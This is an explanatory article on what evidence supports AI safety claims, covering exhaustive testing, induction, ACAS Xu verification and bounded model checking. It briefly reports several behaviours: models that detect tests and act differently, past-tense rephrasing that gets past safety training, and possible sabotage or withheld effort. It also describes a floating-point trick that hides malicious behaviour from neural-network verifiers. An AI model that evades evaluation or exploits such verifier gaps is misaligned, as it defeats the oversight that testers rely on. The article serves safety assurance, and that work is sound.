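# When Exhaustive Checking Suffices and When AI Safety Claims Need Structural Explanations

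## Safety claims and the evidence for them

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system states that a named system has a named property across a named domain of situations. Claims of this kind differ enormously in how much of their domain anyone can inspect. Compare two of them:

- "This filter blocks every command on a list of 40."
- "This model will never sabotage its operator."

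The filter is a small program that sits between an AI system and a computer and refuses dangerous commands, such as one that erases a disk. Anyone can check the claim that it refuses all 40 commands by typing them in. If the filter refuses each one, and always treats the same command the same way, the claim is true. The claim that the model will not commit sabotage cannot be checked this way, because it covers every task that anyone will ever give the model, and 10,000 successful tasks are a tiny part of them. To believe this claim, a tester also needs a reason to think that the other tasks are like the ones tested, or a reason, found in how the model works, why sabotage cannot occur.

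### System, property and domain

Safety engineering's definitions included these parts long before the field turned to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering to the most advanced AI models, quotes a standard definition that requires the developer to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

Even specifying which system a safety claim is about takes care with AI. Most current models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed for every input. The activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they change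 with the input. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software around it usually draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Language models sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can yield a harmless answer once and a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that testers still often take only one answer per prompt. It also cites a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues, who got harmful responses to unsafe prompts just by searching over the sampling settings. A safety claim that omits these settings doesn't fully specify the system it covers. The description should also include the tools and software around the model.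 In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the word "system" only for one or more models together with the other components, such as a chat interface, that put them to use.

A property becomes checkable once someone writes a specification, a precise rule that settles for each case whether the behaviour is acceptable. For the filter, the rule is that the command must not run. Sabotage is much harder to specify. A coding assistant that writes a weak test may be undermining the project or may just have done poor work, and two people reviewing the same record can disagree about which. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes specification, which defines the system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. The strictest form of verification is formal verification,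 a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification across the whole domain. Such a proof does not correct faults in the specification. If the rule against sabotage doesn't cover quietly withheld effort, a system can be proven to meet the rule and still withhold effort.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the limits within which a property's values lie and about how uncertain that may be. "The model is safe" does not meet this definition, but "In customer-service conversations the model reveals another customer's data less than once in a million replies" comes much closer, whether or not it is true.

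The filter claim covers only the 40 commands on the list. It does not cover a forty-first command, or even a listed command with an extra space in it, so a perfect score does not show whether the filter keeps anyone safe. The sabotage claim has no clear boundary. Bengio and colleagues describe "open-ended domains", where developers typically cannot foresee and test every use of a system. One remedy is to make a narrower claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts safety claims and evidence into types, includes a type that holds only within defined operating boundaries. For example, "The model does not sabotage its operator while it translates public documents without internet access" is easier to support than the unrestricted claim. But it also requires evidence that the model will stay within those boundaries.

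### Never, rarely and can

Claims also differ in logical form, which determines what evidence can settle them. A universal claim uses "never" or "always" and is true only if every case in the domain has the property. A statistical claim gives a limit on how often something happens. An existential claim is that the system can do something, and it is true if there is at least one case of it.

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. If a filter is meant to block 40 commands and lets command 17 through, the claim that it blocks all of them is false, whatever the other 39 results are. Likewise, one well-documented act of sabotage refutes the claim that "the model never sabotages its operator" and proves that there is a situation in which it does. A search that finds no sabotage settles the question only if it covered every possible situation.

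Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation, meaning a systematic assessment of what a model can do or tends to do, establishes a lower bound on the model's abilities but no upper bound. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which was tested on exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. The model exploited 5% of these flaws on a benchmark named CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The 5% figure was accurate for the original setup, but it was a very poor guide to what the model could do with different software.

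Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Any such input is a counterexample that disproves the safety claim. When a search finds none, Bengio and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk is low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when the searchers have limited access or resources.

Sampling is well suited to supporting statistical claims. Suppose a tester draws 520 prompts independently and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.57%, this result would still occur about one time in twenty, since 0.9943^520 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this figure for a benchmark of that size. The bound is informative but modest, since a rate just under it would mean more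 than 5,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. It also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it gives no figure for prompts that an attacker writes by hand.

In practice, people often confuse these forms of safety claim. "We found no harmful outputs" describes a test result. Readers tend to take it to mean that the system never produces harmful outputs, but the evidence supports something closer to "it rarely does under conditions like those tested".

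### From tested cases to untested ones

Drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones requires inference. Inductive inference relies on untested cases resembling tested ones. A deductive conclusion must be true if its premises are, and premises about a machine can describe how it is built.

A test result on its own carries no information about how a program will handle another input. Suppose a program answers yes or no to ten possible inputs, and a tester has checked six of the answers and found them all correct. The other four answers can come out in 16 ways, from all right to all wrong, and every one is consistent with the six results. Averaged over all 16, the program gets half of the untested inputs wrong, the same rate one would have estimated before any testing. The "no free lunch" theorem in learning theory generalizes this result. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) argues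 that for a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) trained on some set of examples, and for essentially any error rate, there is a possible world in which the classifier has exactly that error rate on everything outside the set.

Nobody believes that the 16 possibilities are equally likely, because programs and the world they deal with have regularities. But this is a further assumption that the six tests did not establish.

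In 1739, David Hume identified the premise behind inferences from past cases to new ones, which is that cases outside our experience resemble those within it. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument with Hume's own example of bread. If we conclude that the next piece of bread will nourish people because all bread of this kind has done so until now, we are assuming this uniformity principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature changes its course. Experience cannot establish it either, because we would have to assume the principle to infer that it will keep holding from the fact that it has held so far. Hume did not dispute that people reason this way, and philosophers still disagree about whether the problem has a solution.

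Machine learning depends on the assumption that a hypothesis fitting a large enough set of training examples will also fit new ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) ties this assumption, formulated by Mitchell, to Hume's principle. The assumption works very well in ordinary use, so for someone judging a safety claim, the general problem of induction matters less than whether the untested cases resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect safety.

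There is often specific reason to doubt that a model will behave in untested cases as it did in tested ones. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training, although a human reader would see almost the same request. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The second finding is more damaging to induction, because if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, all the tested cases share a feature that the cases of interest lack. Running more tests only adds more cases with that feature.

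Kaur breaks the missing premise into three conditions. The sample must be large enough to separate a signal from noise, the test inputs must represent those the system will meet in use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than familiarity with the test items. More tests of the same sort help only with the first condition. If a model misbehaves only on a class of inputs that the test almost never includes but real users almost always send, it could pass every test and still cause harm in nearly all real use. Kaur concludes that, without an assumption linking the distribution of test inputs to that of real inputs, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

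### Reasons that come from construction

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the same difficulty in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, and that the remaining hope is to take its structure into account. This is the source of his famous remark that testing can show the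 presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds a necessary exception, which is that testing every input does prove correctness when the set of inputs is finite, as it is for the 40 commands.

Suppose the filter is changed to hold a list of five approved commands and refuse anything that does not match one of them exactly. The claim "No command outside the list gets through" now covers an unlimited number of commands, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A programmer can still establish it by reading a few lines of code, because every command passes through the comparison and only a match leads to execution. This is a structural explanation, an account of a system's behaviour derived from its construction. It does not rely on similarities between commands, so it also applies to commands nobody has run.

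Deduction also depends on premises. The code that the programmer read must be the code that runs, the hardware must execute it correctly, and there must be no way to bypass it. Expecting the hardware to work tomorrow as it did today is itself inductive, so Hume's problem of induction remains. But these premises concern a few identifiable facts about one machine, and an engineer can check most of them.

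Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can inspect its whole construction but can barely interpret it. The weights, together with the program that runs them, determine what the network computes on every possible input, tested or not, so in principle one could deduce its behaviour from them. But there are billions or trillions of weights, no engineer chose them individually, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The literature reflects this difficulty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recognises "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as a separate type, but lists only six core references for it, against more than two dozen for evidence from testing, red-teaming and user studies.

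### The missing premise

Safety engineers write down their premises in an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Doing so tends to expose gaps. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) considers a developer who argues that a model's outputs are fair because its training included a fairness constraint. The developer has left out the premise that the constraint is reliable and appropriate, which the conclusion depends on. The paper calls the step that links evidence to a claim a "warrant". The argument "The model will not sabotage its operator, because it did not do so in 10,000 trials" also lacks a warrant.

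*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a way to handle such gaps. A step in an argument is deductive if the smaller claims entail the larger one and inductive if they only suggest it. Early drafts may contain inductive steps, but every step should eventually be deductive. Until then, a tool could add a placeholder claim that completes the logic and is visibly unsupported by evidence. For the sabotage claim, the placeholder might read: "If the model would sabotage its operator in any situation, it would have done so in at least one of these trials." Together with the 10,000 clean results, this entails that the model would never sabotage its operator, so the whole difficulty is now to justify the placeholder.

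The strength of a safety claim depends on whether it needs a premise about untested cases and, if so, where that premise can come from. The claim about the 40 commands needs no such premise, because the tests cover every command. For the claim about the model, which does need one, a developer might look for a proof that some limited set of cases stands in for all the others, weaken "never" to "rarely" and defend a way of sampling, or try to work out from the weights why the model behaves as it does.

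## When checking every input is a proof

Trying all 40 commands on the filter's list can prove that it blocks them, because the claim is only shorthand for 40 smaller ones. The same reasoning works for a million cases or a billion, but a complete set of passes amounts to a proof only under certain conditions:

- The domain is finite, and small enough to get through.
- No input from outside the domain can reach the system.
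- The output depends only on the input, so a case that passed once will pass again.
- The specification correctly separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.
- The system in use is the same one that the testers checked.

### How many inputs are too many

Computers store a number in a fixed number of bits, so a function of one number has a finite domain. A 32-bit input has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A second 32-bit input squares this count.

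| Domain | Number of cases | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> years |
| Prompts of ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10<sup>50</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> years |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Ten tokens make a short sentence, and no conceivable computer could run a model on every sentence of that length.

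Real tests often check fewer than a billion inputs a second. The programming language Rust has a test that takes about an hour to go through every 32-bit floating-point number (the usual computer format for fractions). Its programmers note in the code that the same test is infeasible for larger formats.

Researchers still use exhaustive checks of this size. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) wrote 912 problems to test eight software verifiers. These tools analyse a program's code to try to prove that it cannot break a given rule. The researchers needed to know the right answers beforehand, and for problems about common mathematical functions they found them by trying every possible 32-bit input. They also trained 16 networks that each take a single input, and ran each one on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about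 2.15 billion values. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the 912 problems correctly and 3% incorrectly.

One of the functions was SoftSign, which divides a number x by 1 + |x|. Its value never falls as x grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger 15.00000286. Checking every pair of inputs to show that a function never falls would take 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> comparisons. But it is enough to compare each number with the next larger one, because a function that never falls between neighbours never falls at all. This reasoning replaces an impossible check with one that takes seconds or hours.

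Enumeration also soon becomes impractical for everyday data. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses US census data to test whether networks that predict a person's income treat men and women alike. A network that takes only a person's sex as input has two possible inputs. With four facts about the person there are 38,000, and with eight there are 2.4 billion. Enumeration was faster than the paper's symbolic method, which handles whole ranges of inputs at once, only for networks with up to three facts.

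### Designing a system that can be enumerated

A designer can sometimes shrink the domain. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft that comes near. Its designers first computed a table with a score for every possible action in millions of situations. The table was two gigabytes, too large for practical flight hardware, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling 2.4 megabytes, to imitate it. The networks accept any measurement, including values between the table's entries, so nobody could check every input any more. Proving safety properties of these networks became a standard challenge for verification researchers.

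*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposed a way to make it possible again to check every input to the networks. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Jia and Rinard added a step before the network that rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the original table. There are 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible states. These are the only inputs the network can receive, so running it on all of them shows its output in every possible case.

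Regulations prevented Jia and Rinard from using the original training data, so they trained two networks of their own on a similar table. On a single processor core, the larger network took 0.866 seconds to process all 860,672 states. ReluVal, a symbolic verifier, took 171.239 seconds on several cores to check a single safety property of the same network. For the smaller network, enumeration took 0.384 seconds and ReluVal took 0.622. Moving to the larger network multiplied ReluVal's time by 275 but the enumeration time by little more than two, because enumeration only runs the network and does not analyse its internals. The outputs from one pass can also be used to check every property, with extra time needed only to compare them with each rule. The property in the comparison concerned only 60 of the states, which took 0.002 seconds to process. ReluVal had a harder task, however, because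 it had to cover every value in a continuous region, while enumeration covered only the rounded ones.

Rounding makes the system's decisions coarser. Unless the aircraft are exactly in a state listed in the table, the system acts as if they were in the nearest listed one. The listed directions are 9 degrees apart, so the system can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, and it treats a speed of 170 as 150. The networks also imitate the table imperfectly, with or without rounding. The larger network matched the table's action in 98.54% of the states and the smaller one in 96.87%. Even the larger network differed from the table in about 12,600 states. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations to argue that such coarse decisions still keep aircraft apart. Enumeration can prove that the rounded system obeys a rule, but the evidence that rounding does little harm comes from these simulations,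 which cover only a sample of possible flights.

Exhaustive checking suits systems with few possible inputs. Five measurements with ten levels each give 100,000 states, but 50 such measurements give 10<sup>50</sup>, as many as the ten-token prompts.

The rounding step must also keep unlisted inputs from reaching the network. For evenly spaced values, Jia and Rinard's formula rounds to the nearest step but sets no maximum. A speed of 300 would therefore stay 300, although the highest listed speed is 200, and the network would run on a state that nobody had checked. One extra line of code could cap the speed at 200 and restore the proof. But the original ACAS Xu networks handle speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). With the cap, the system would treat a fast jet as a slow aircraft, so it could pass every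 check and still be dangerous.

### Checking the right rule

Exhaustive checking does not protect against a wrong specification. The property that Jia and Rinard tested requires the network to answer "strong left" when an intruder is in a certain region nearby, even if its previous advice was "weak right". But when they describe the check, they write that the network must always answer "weak right". This is probably a writing error, and it doesn't affect the timings. However, a program with the same error could check all 60 states correctly and still prove the wrong property.

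Whether aircraft stay apart depends on a whole series of decisions and on how the aircraft move in between, so even a correct rule about single decisions does not establish that they will. Bak and Tran therefore applied rounding to entire flights and worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They divided all near-collisions into small groups by position, heading and speed, and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on the rounded states there and kept those where the networks would have given the command that led to the near-collision. They repeated this second by second until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts operating. If no sequence of states leads back that far, the rounded system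 can never cause or permit a near-collision.

The proof failed for the full range of speeds. Within about a minute the search found near-collisions, which also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the flights without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path.

The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the rounded system, and they warn that the original could still be unsafe where the rounded one is safe. It also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight ahead. It checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second.

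### Hidden inputs

ACAS Xu takes its previous advice as an input, so testers can include its memory in the enumeration. Other systems have memory that is not part of the input. If a filter refuses a command twice and allows it the third time, a test that tries each command once will miss the failure.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when a tester turns off random sampling so that the model always picks the most probable token. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions.

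The variation arises because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the computer splits up long sums. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, because the format has no room for the 1 next to such a large number, while 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1. These small differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

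So the number of other people using the service is an input, and no list of prompts includes it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that results were identical to the last bit when the hardware model, software, number format and batch size were fixed. The exceptions were a few routines that add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. The size of the batch affected the results, but the content of the other requests in it never did.

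An engineer can handle this by treating the batch size as another input, which multiplies the number of cases, or by rewriting the routines so that batch size doesn't affect the output. With rewritten routines, all 1,000 runs gave the same completion. Cankaya estimates that this approach reduces speed by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own version.

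### The network that was checked and the one that runs

Most verifiers prove things about a network that uses exact numbers, while the computer runs a version with rounding errors. These errors are normally tiny, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can use them to change a network's behaviour completely. They added a unit to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The unit computes 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and one of these results makes the network give wrong answers. With the same weights, the network scored 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other.

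Another version behaved differently depending on the order of the additions. On the same graphics processor and software library, it scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time. Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers on their altered networks, and all eight missed both the trick based on number formats and the hardest one based on order. They believe a reliable verifier would need to make strong assumptions about the machine running the network, down to the order of operations.

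Enumeration can avoid this problem, because testers can run the actual program on the actual machine, as Jia and Rinard recommend. In their own experiment, however, they fed the states to the network in batches on a workstation, while an aircraft would process its measurements one set at a time. In an honestly trained network, this difference could change the result only where two actions have almost the same score, but a proof has to cover those states too. Running the 860,672 states one by one on the flight computer would remove this difference and take little computation.

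Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters with and without an attacker. The study used a program that certifies, for a given image, that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Murray and two colleagues had earlier formally proved this program correct for exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained networks and found none for test images at the usual size of change, only for changes many orders of magnitude smaller.

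Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding a million to every unit's value in one layer and cancelling the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. The danger looks small for a network from a trusted source, but someone who receives a network from a stranger cannot rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

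Murray solves this by adding an allowance for rounding to every certificate. This takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. Murray checked the underlying theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. But here too, the software that issues the certificates is a separate program that has not been verified this way.

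### What a complete table leaves unexplained

A table of the network's answers for all 860,672 states would let anyone look up a decision or check a new rule about single decisions. But it wouldn't explain why the network recommends a left turn in one state and a right turn in the next, or help predict what the network would do with finer rounding or after more training.

Cankaya's work includes a purer example. Graphics processors have a built-in instruction that computes powers of two with slight errors. Cankaya ran it on every 32-bit input and saved the results in a four-gigabyte table, so an ordinary processor can reproduce them exactly. The table predicts every output without explaining how the circuit produces it. A chip with a different circuit needs a new table.

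Once every state in a domain has been checked, a universal claim about that domain does not need an explanation of the network, because the explanation would only serve to draw conclusions about unchecked states. Bak and Tran suggest that rounded systems could be attractive for certification because exhaustive checking works for any network, whatever its size or design.

Even if every row passes, the table alone cannot establish that its rows cover every possible case. An engineer has to read the code that rounds and caps the measurements and confirm that the network receives its inputs in no other way. This is also a structural explanation, but it concerns a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't require understanding the network's thousands of weights.

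## Bounded model checking and the depth at which it becomes complete

To catch a fault that depends on earlier commands, such as the filter failing on the third attempt, testers have to try sequences of commands. Forty commands form about 10<sup>16</sup> different sequences of length ten. Sequences can also be arbitrarily long, so testers need a way to know when they can stop.

Bounded model checking searches all executions of a system for a violation, up to a fixed number of steps. That number is a completeness threshold if finding no violation within it proves that there is none beyond it.

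### From a system to a formula

A model checker treats a system as a set of states connected by transitions. A state records everything that can affect what the system does next, and a transition is a step from one state to another. The system starts in an initial state, and the specification marks some states as bad. The claim to check is that no series of transitions leads from an initial state to a bad one.

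*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of two programs that share a resource, such as a printer, and must never use it at the same time. Each program is either waiting (0) or using the resource (1), so two bits describe the state. The system starts in 00 and must never reach 11. From 00, either program can start using the resource, which leads to 10 or 01, and from there the system returns to 00, so it can never reach 11. Biere and colleagues then add a faulty transition from 10 to 11.

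To search two steps ahead, the model checker makes three copies of the state, s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and combines the conditions on them into a single formula:

I(s<sub>0</sub>) ∧ T(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) ∧ T(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) ∧ (B(s<sub>0</sub>) ∨ B(s<sub>1</sub>) ∨ B(s<sub>2</sub>))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula requires that s<sub>0</sub> is an initial state (I), that each step is an allowed transition (T) and that at least one of the three states is bad (B). Engineers call this unrolling the system. Every bit is a true-or-false variable. Deciding whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and a program that does this is a SAT solver.

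For the faulty system the solver finds the values 00, 10, 11, which describe the failure step by step. If no combination works, no execution of up to two steps reaches a bad state, and the model checker tries three steps. The solver rules out many executions at once instead of going through them one by one. When it deduces that a certain bit must be 0, for example, it discards every combination in which that bit is 1.

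The solver's answer is reliable only if the formula describes the design accurately. In the example as Biere and colleagues print it, the transition condition fixes only one of the two bits of the next state, so it also allows a direct jump from 00 to 11. A solver given this formula would report a collision after one step even in the correct design. Leaving out a real transition could instead hide a fault.

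Early model checkers listed the reachable states one by one and could handle a few million. Later ones stored whole sets of states in compact form and could handle 10<sup>20</sup> or more, but often ran out of memory. In the experiments that Biere and colleagues describe, the SAT method did better than these when the bound was small, typically no more than 60 to 80 steps. They add that it cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases, and that engineers mainly use it to find bugs.

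### When the search can stop

A 4-bit counter holds a number from 0 to 15. Suppose it starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 15. Suppose also that 10 is a bad value.

| Steps searched | Values covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 to 9 | No violation |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | Violation at step 10 |
| 15 | 0 to 15 | Every state covered |

The search to depth 9 is correct about the first nine steps but doesn't check the tenth. After 15 steps, the counter only repeats values it has already held. If a search to that depth found no violation of some other rule about the counter's value, the counter would never violate that rule. The counter's completeness threshold is therefore 15.

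Every system with finitely many states has a depth at which bounded model checking becomes complete. If a path passes through the same state twice, it contains a loop, and removing the loop gives a shorter path to the same destination. A system with *n* states can therefore reach every reachable state within *n* − 1 steps.

Many systems need far fewer steps. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, derive thresholds from two measurements. The diameter is the length of the longest path among the shortest paths between each pair of reachable states. To show that no bad state is reachable, it is enough to consider the shortest paths that start from an initial state. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. It is never smaller than the diameter, because a shortest path never repeats a state.

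For the 4-bit counter, which has only one route, the diameter and the recurrence diameter are both 15 when measured from the start. The two can also differ greatly. If a system has 1,000 states and can move from any state to any other in one step, its diameter is 1 and its recurrence diameter is 999.

The threshold has to be measured on the system that will run. In the correct version of the two programs, every reachable state is at most one step from the start, so the threshold is 1. The added fault creates a state two steps away. An engineer who used the intended design's threshold to check the faulty version would stop one step too early.

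Some claims say that something good will eventually happen, for instance that the first program will get its turn. That claim is false for the two programs, because the second can take every turn. A violation of such a claim is a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever, so the search has to go deep enough to find both the path and the loop. Clarke and colleagues combine the system with a small automaton that detects violations. They prove that a sufficient depth is the smaller of two values for this combined system. The first is its longest shortest path from the start plus its diameter, and the second is its longest loop-free path from the start plus one.

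### Why a tight threshold is hard to find

The smallest possible threshold is useless as a shortcut, because knowing it would almost settle whether the system has a violation. It is 0 if there is no violation, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest one. Clarke and colleagues therefore look for a larger number that depends on the layout of the transitions and not on which states are bad.

A computer can quickly find the diameter of a small network of states, but a circuit with *n* bits of memory can have 2<sup>n</sup> states, which may be too many even to list. The alternative is a formula expressing that every state reachable in *i* + 1 steps is also reachable in *i* steps or fewer. Such a formula combines "for every path" with "there is another path", which makes it much harder to solve than an ordinary SAT problem.

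The recurrence diameter is easier to express, because a SAT solver only has to look for one path on which all states differ. The simplest formula for this compares every pair of states, which takes 5,050 comparisons for a path of 100 steps. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) gives a formula whose size grows only slightly faster than the length of the path. But the recurrence diameter can be much larger than the depth needed, as it is for the system with 1,000 states.

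In the worst case, the threshold grows exponentially with the number of bits, and so does the unrolled formula. Known methods for solving the formula can take time exponential in its size. Clarke and colleagues call the whole procedure doubly exponential, while other model-checking methods are only singly exponential.

Clarke and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A chain of 30 forks, where the two branches of each fork meet again before the next one, has 91 states but more than a billion paths from one end to the other. A method that records the states it has visited needs little more than 91 steps, while a SAT solver may in the worst case go through all the paths. Clarke and colleagues tried adding a record of visited states to the solver, but this made it slower in practice. Biere had reached the same conclusion in unpublished work in 2001.

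Diameters are often smaller in practice than in the worst case. In one hardware study that Clarke and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. They name counters as the main cause of exponentially long loop-free paths in circuits.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The theoretical worst-case time for solving the hardest formulas fell in October 2026. Until then, most complexity theorists had worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. The hypothesis states that the worst-case time for *n* variables grows at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup>, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published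 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The result applies to bounded model checking because a program can turn any unrolled formula into a 3-SAT formula by adding variables, roughly one for each logic gate at each step. The worst-case time for such formulas now grows more slowly than any exponential of the form 2<sup>cn</sup>, but it can still be enormous. For example, 2<sup>n/log n</sup> also grows more slowly, yet for a million variables it is about 2<sup>50,000</sup> operations.

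P versus NP, the question of whether SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables, remains open. The refutation does not make today's solvers faster either. In 2003, solvers were already handling formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, although the best worst-case bounds were too weak to guarantee a solution in practical time. They could do this because formulas from real designs contain regularities that solvers can exploit. It will take experiments to find out whether the new algorithms lead to better solvers.

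If a system needs 2<sup>63</sup> steps to reach all its states, its unrolled formula contains 2<sup>63</sup> copies of the transition rule, and no computer could write it down. Neither a faster algorithm nor a proof that P equals NP would shorten the formula.

### Proof by induction

A 64-bit counter is enough to create this problem. Suppose it starts at 0, increases by 2 at each step, and returns to 0 when it overflows, and the property to check is that it is always even. The counter passes through 2<sup>63</sup> values, and checking a billion of them per second would take 292 years.

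But two observations prove the claim: the counter starts at an even number, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, including when the counter returns to 0. Evenness is an invariant, a property that always holds because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. This is a proof by induction. A SAT solver can check the second observation with a single copy of the transition rule, by looking for an even value whose successor is odd. Adding 2 never changes the last bit, so the solver immediately finds that no such value exists.

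Simple induction fails for many true claims. Suppose a program starts a sequence with 1 and 1 and computes each later term by adding the previous two. In exact arithmetic, no term is ever negative. Simple induction cannot prove this because it assumes only that the latest term is not negative. The term before it might be −5, which could make the next term negative. The proof works if it assumes that neither of the last two terms is negative, because then their sum cannot be negative.

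This is k-induction with k = 2. The general method, which Sheeran and colleagues proposed, first uses ordinary bounded model checking to verify that the claim holds for the first k states. It then checks whether k good states in a row always lead to another good one.

Sometimes a larger k hardly helps. The 64-bit counter never equals 7, because it is always even. But the induction step considers all states, including unreachable ones such as 5, which satisfies the rule "not 7" but is followed by 7. Looking further back gives 3 and 5, then 1, 3 and 5, and this chain of odd numbers can grow to almost 2<sup>63</sup> values before it repeats. Clarke and colleagues note that k can be as large as the completeness threshold in the worst case. Proving the stronger claim that the counter is always even avoids the long chain and implies that the counter is never 7.

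Finding the stronger claim is usually the hard part. Software can help by deriving candidate invariants from a bounded search that found no violation. Clarke and colleagues mention methods of this kind by McMillan, which reached a proof before the completeness threshold in all of McMillan's own examples. In the worst case, these methods too can have to search as deep as the threshold.

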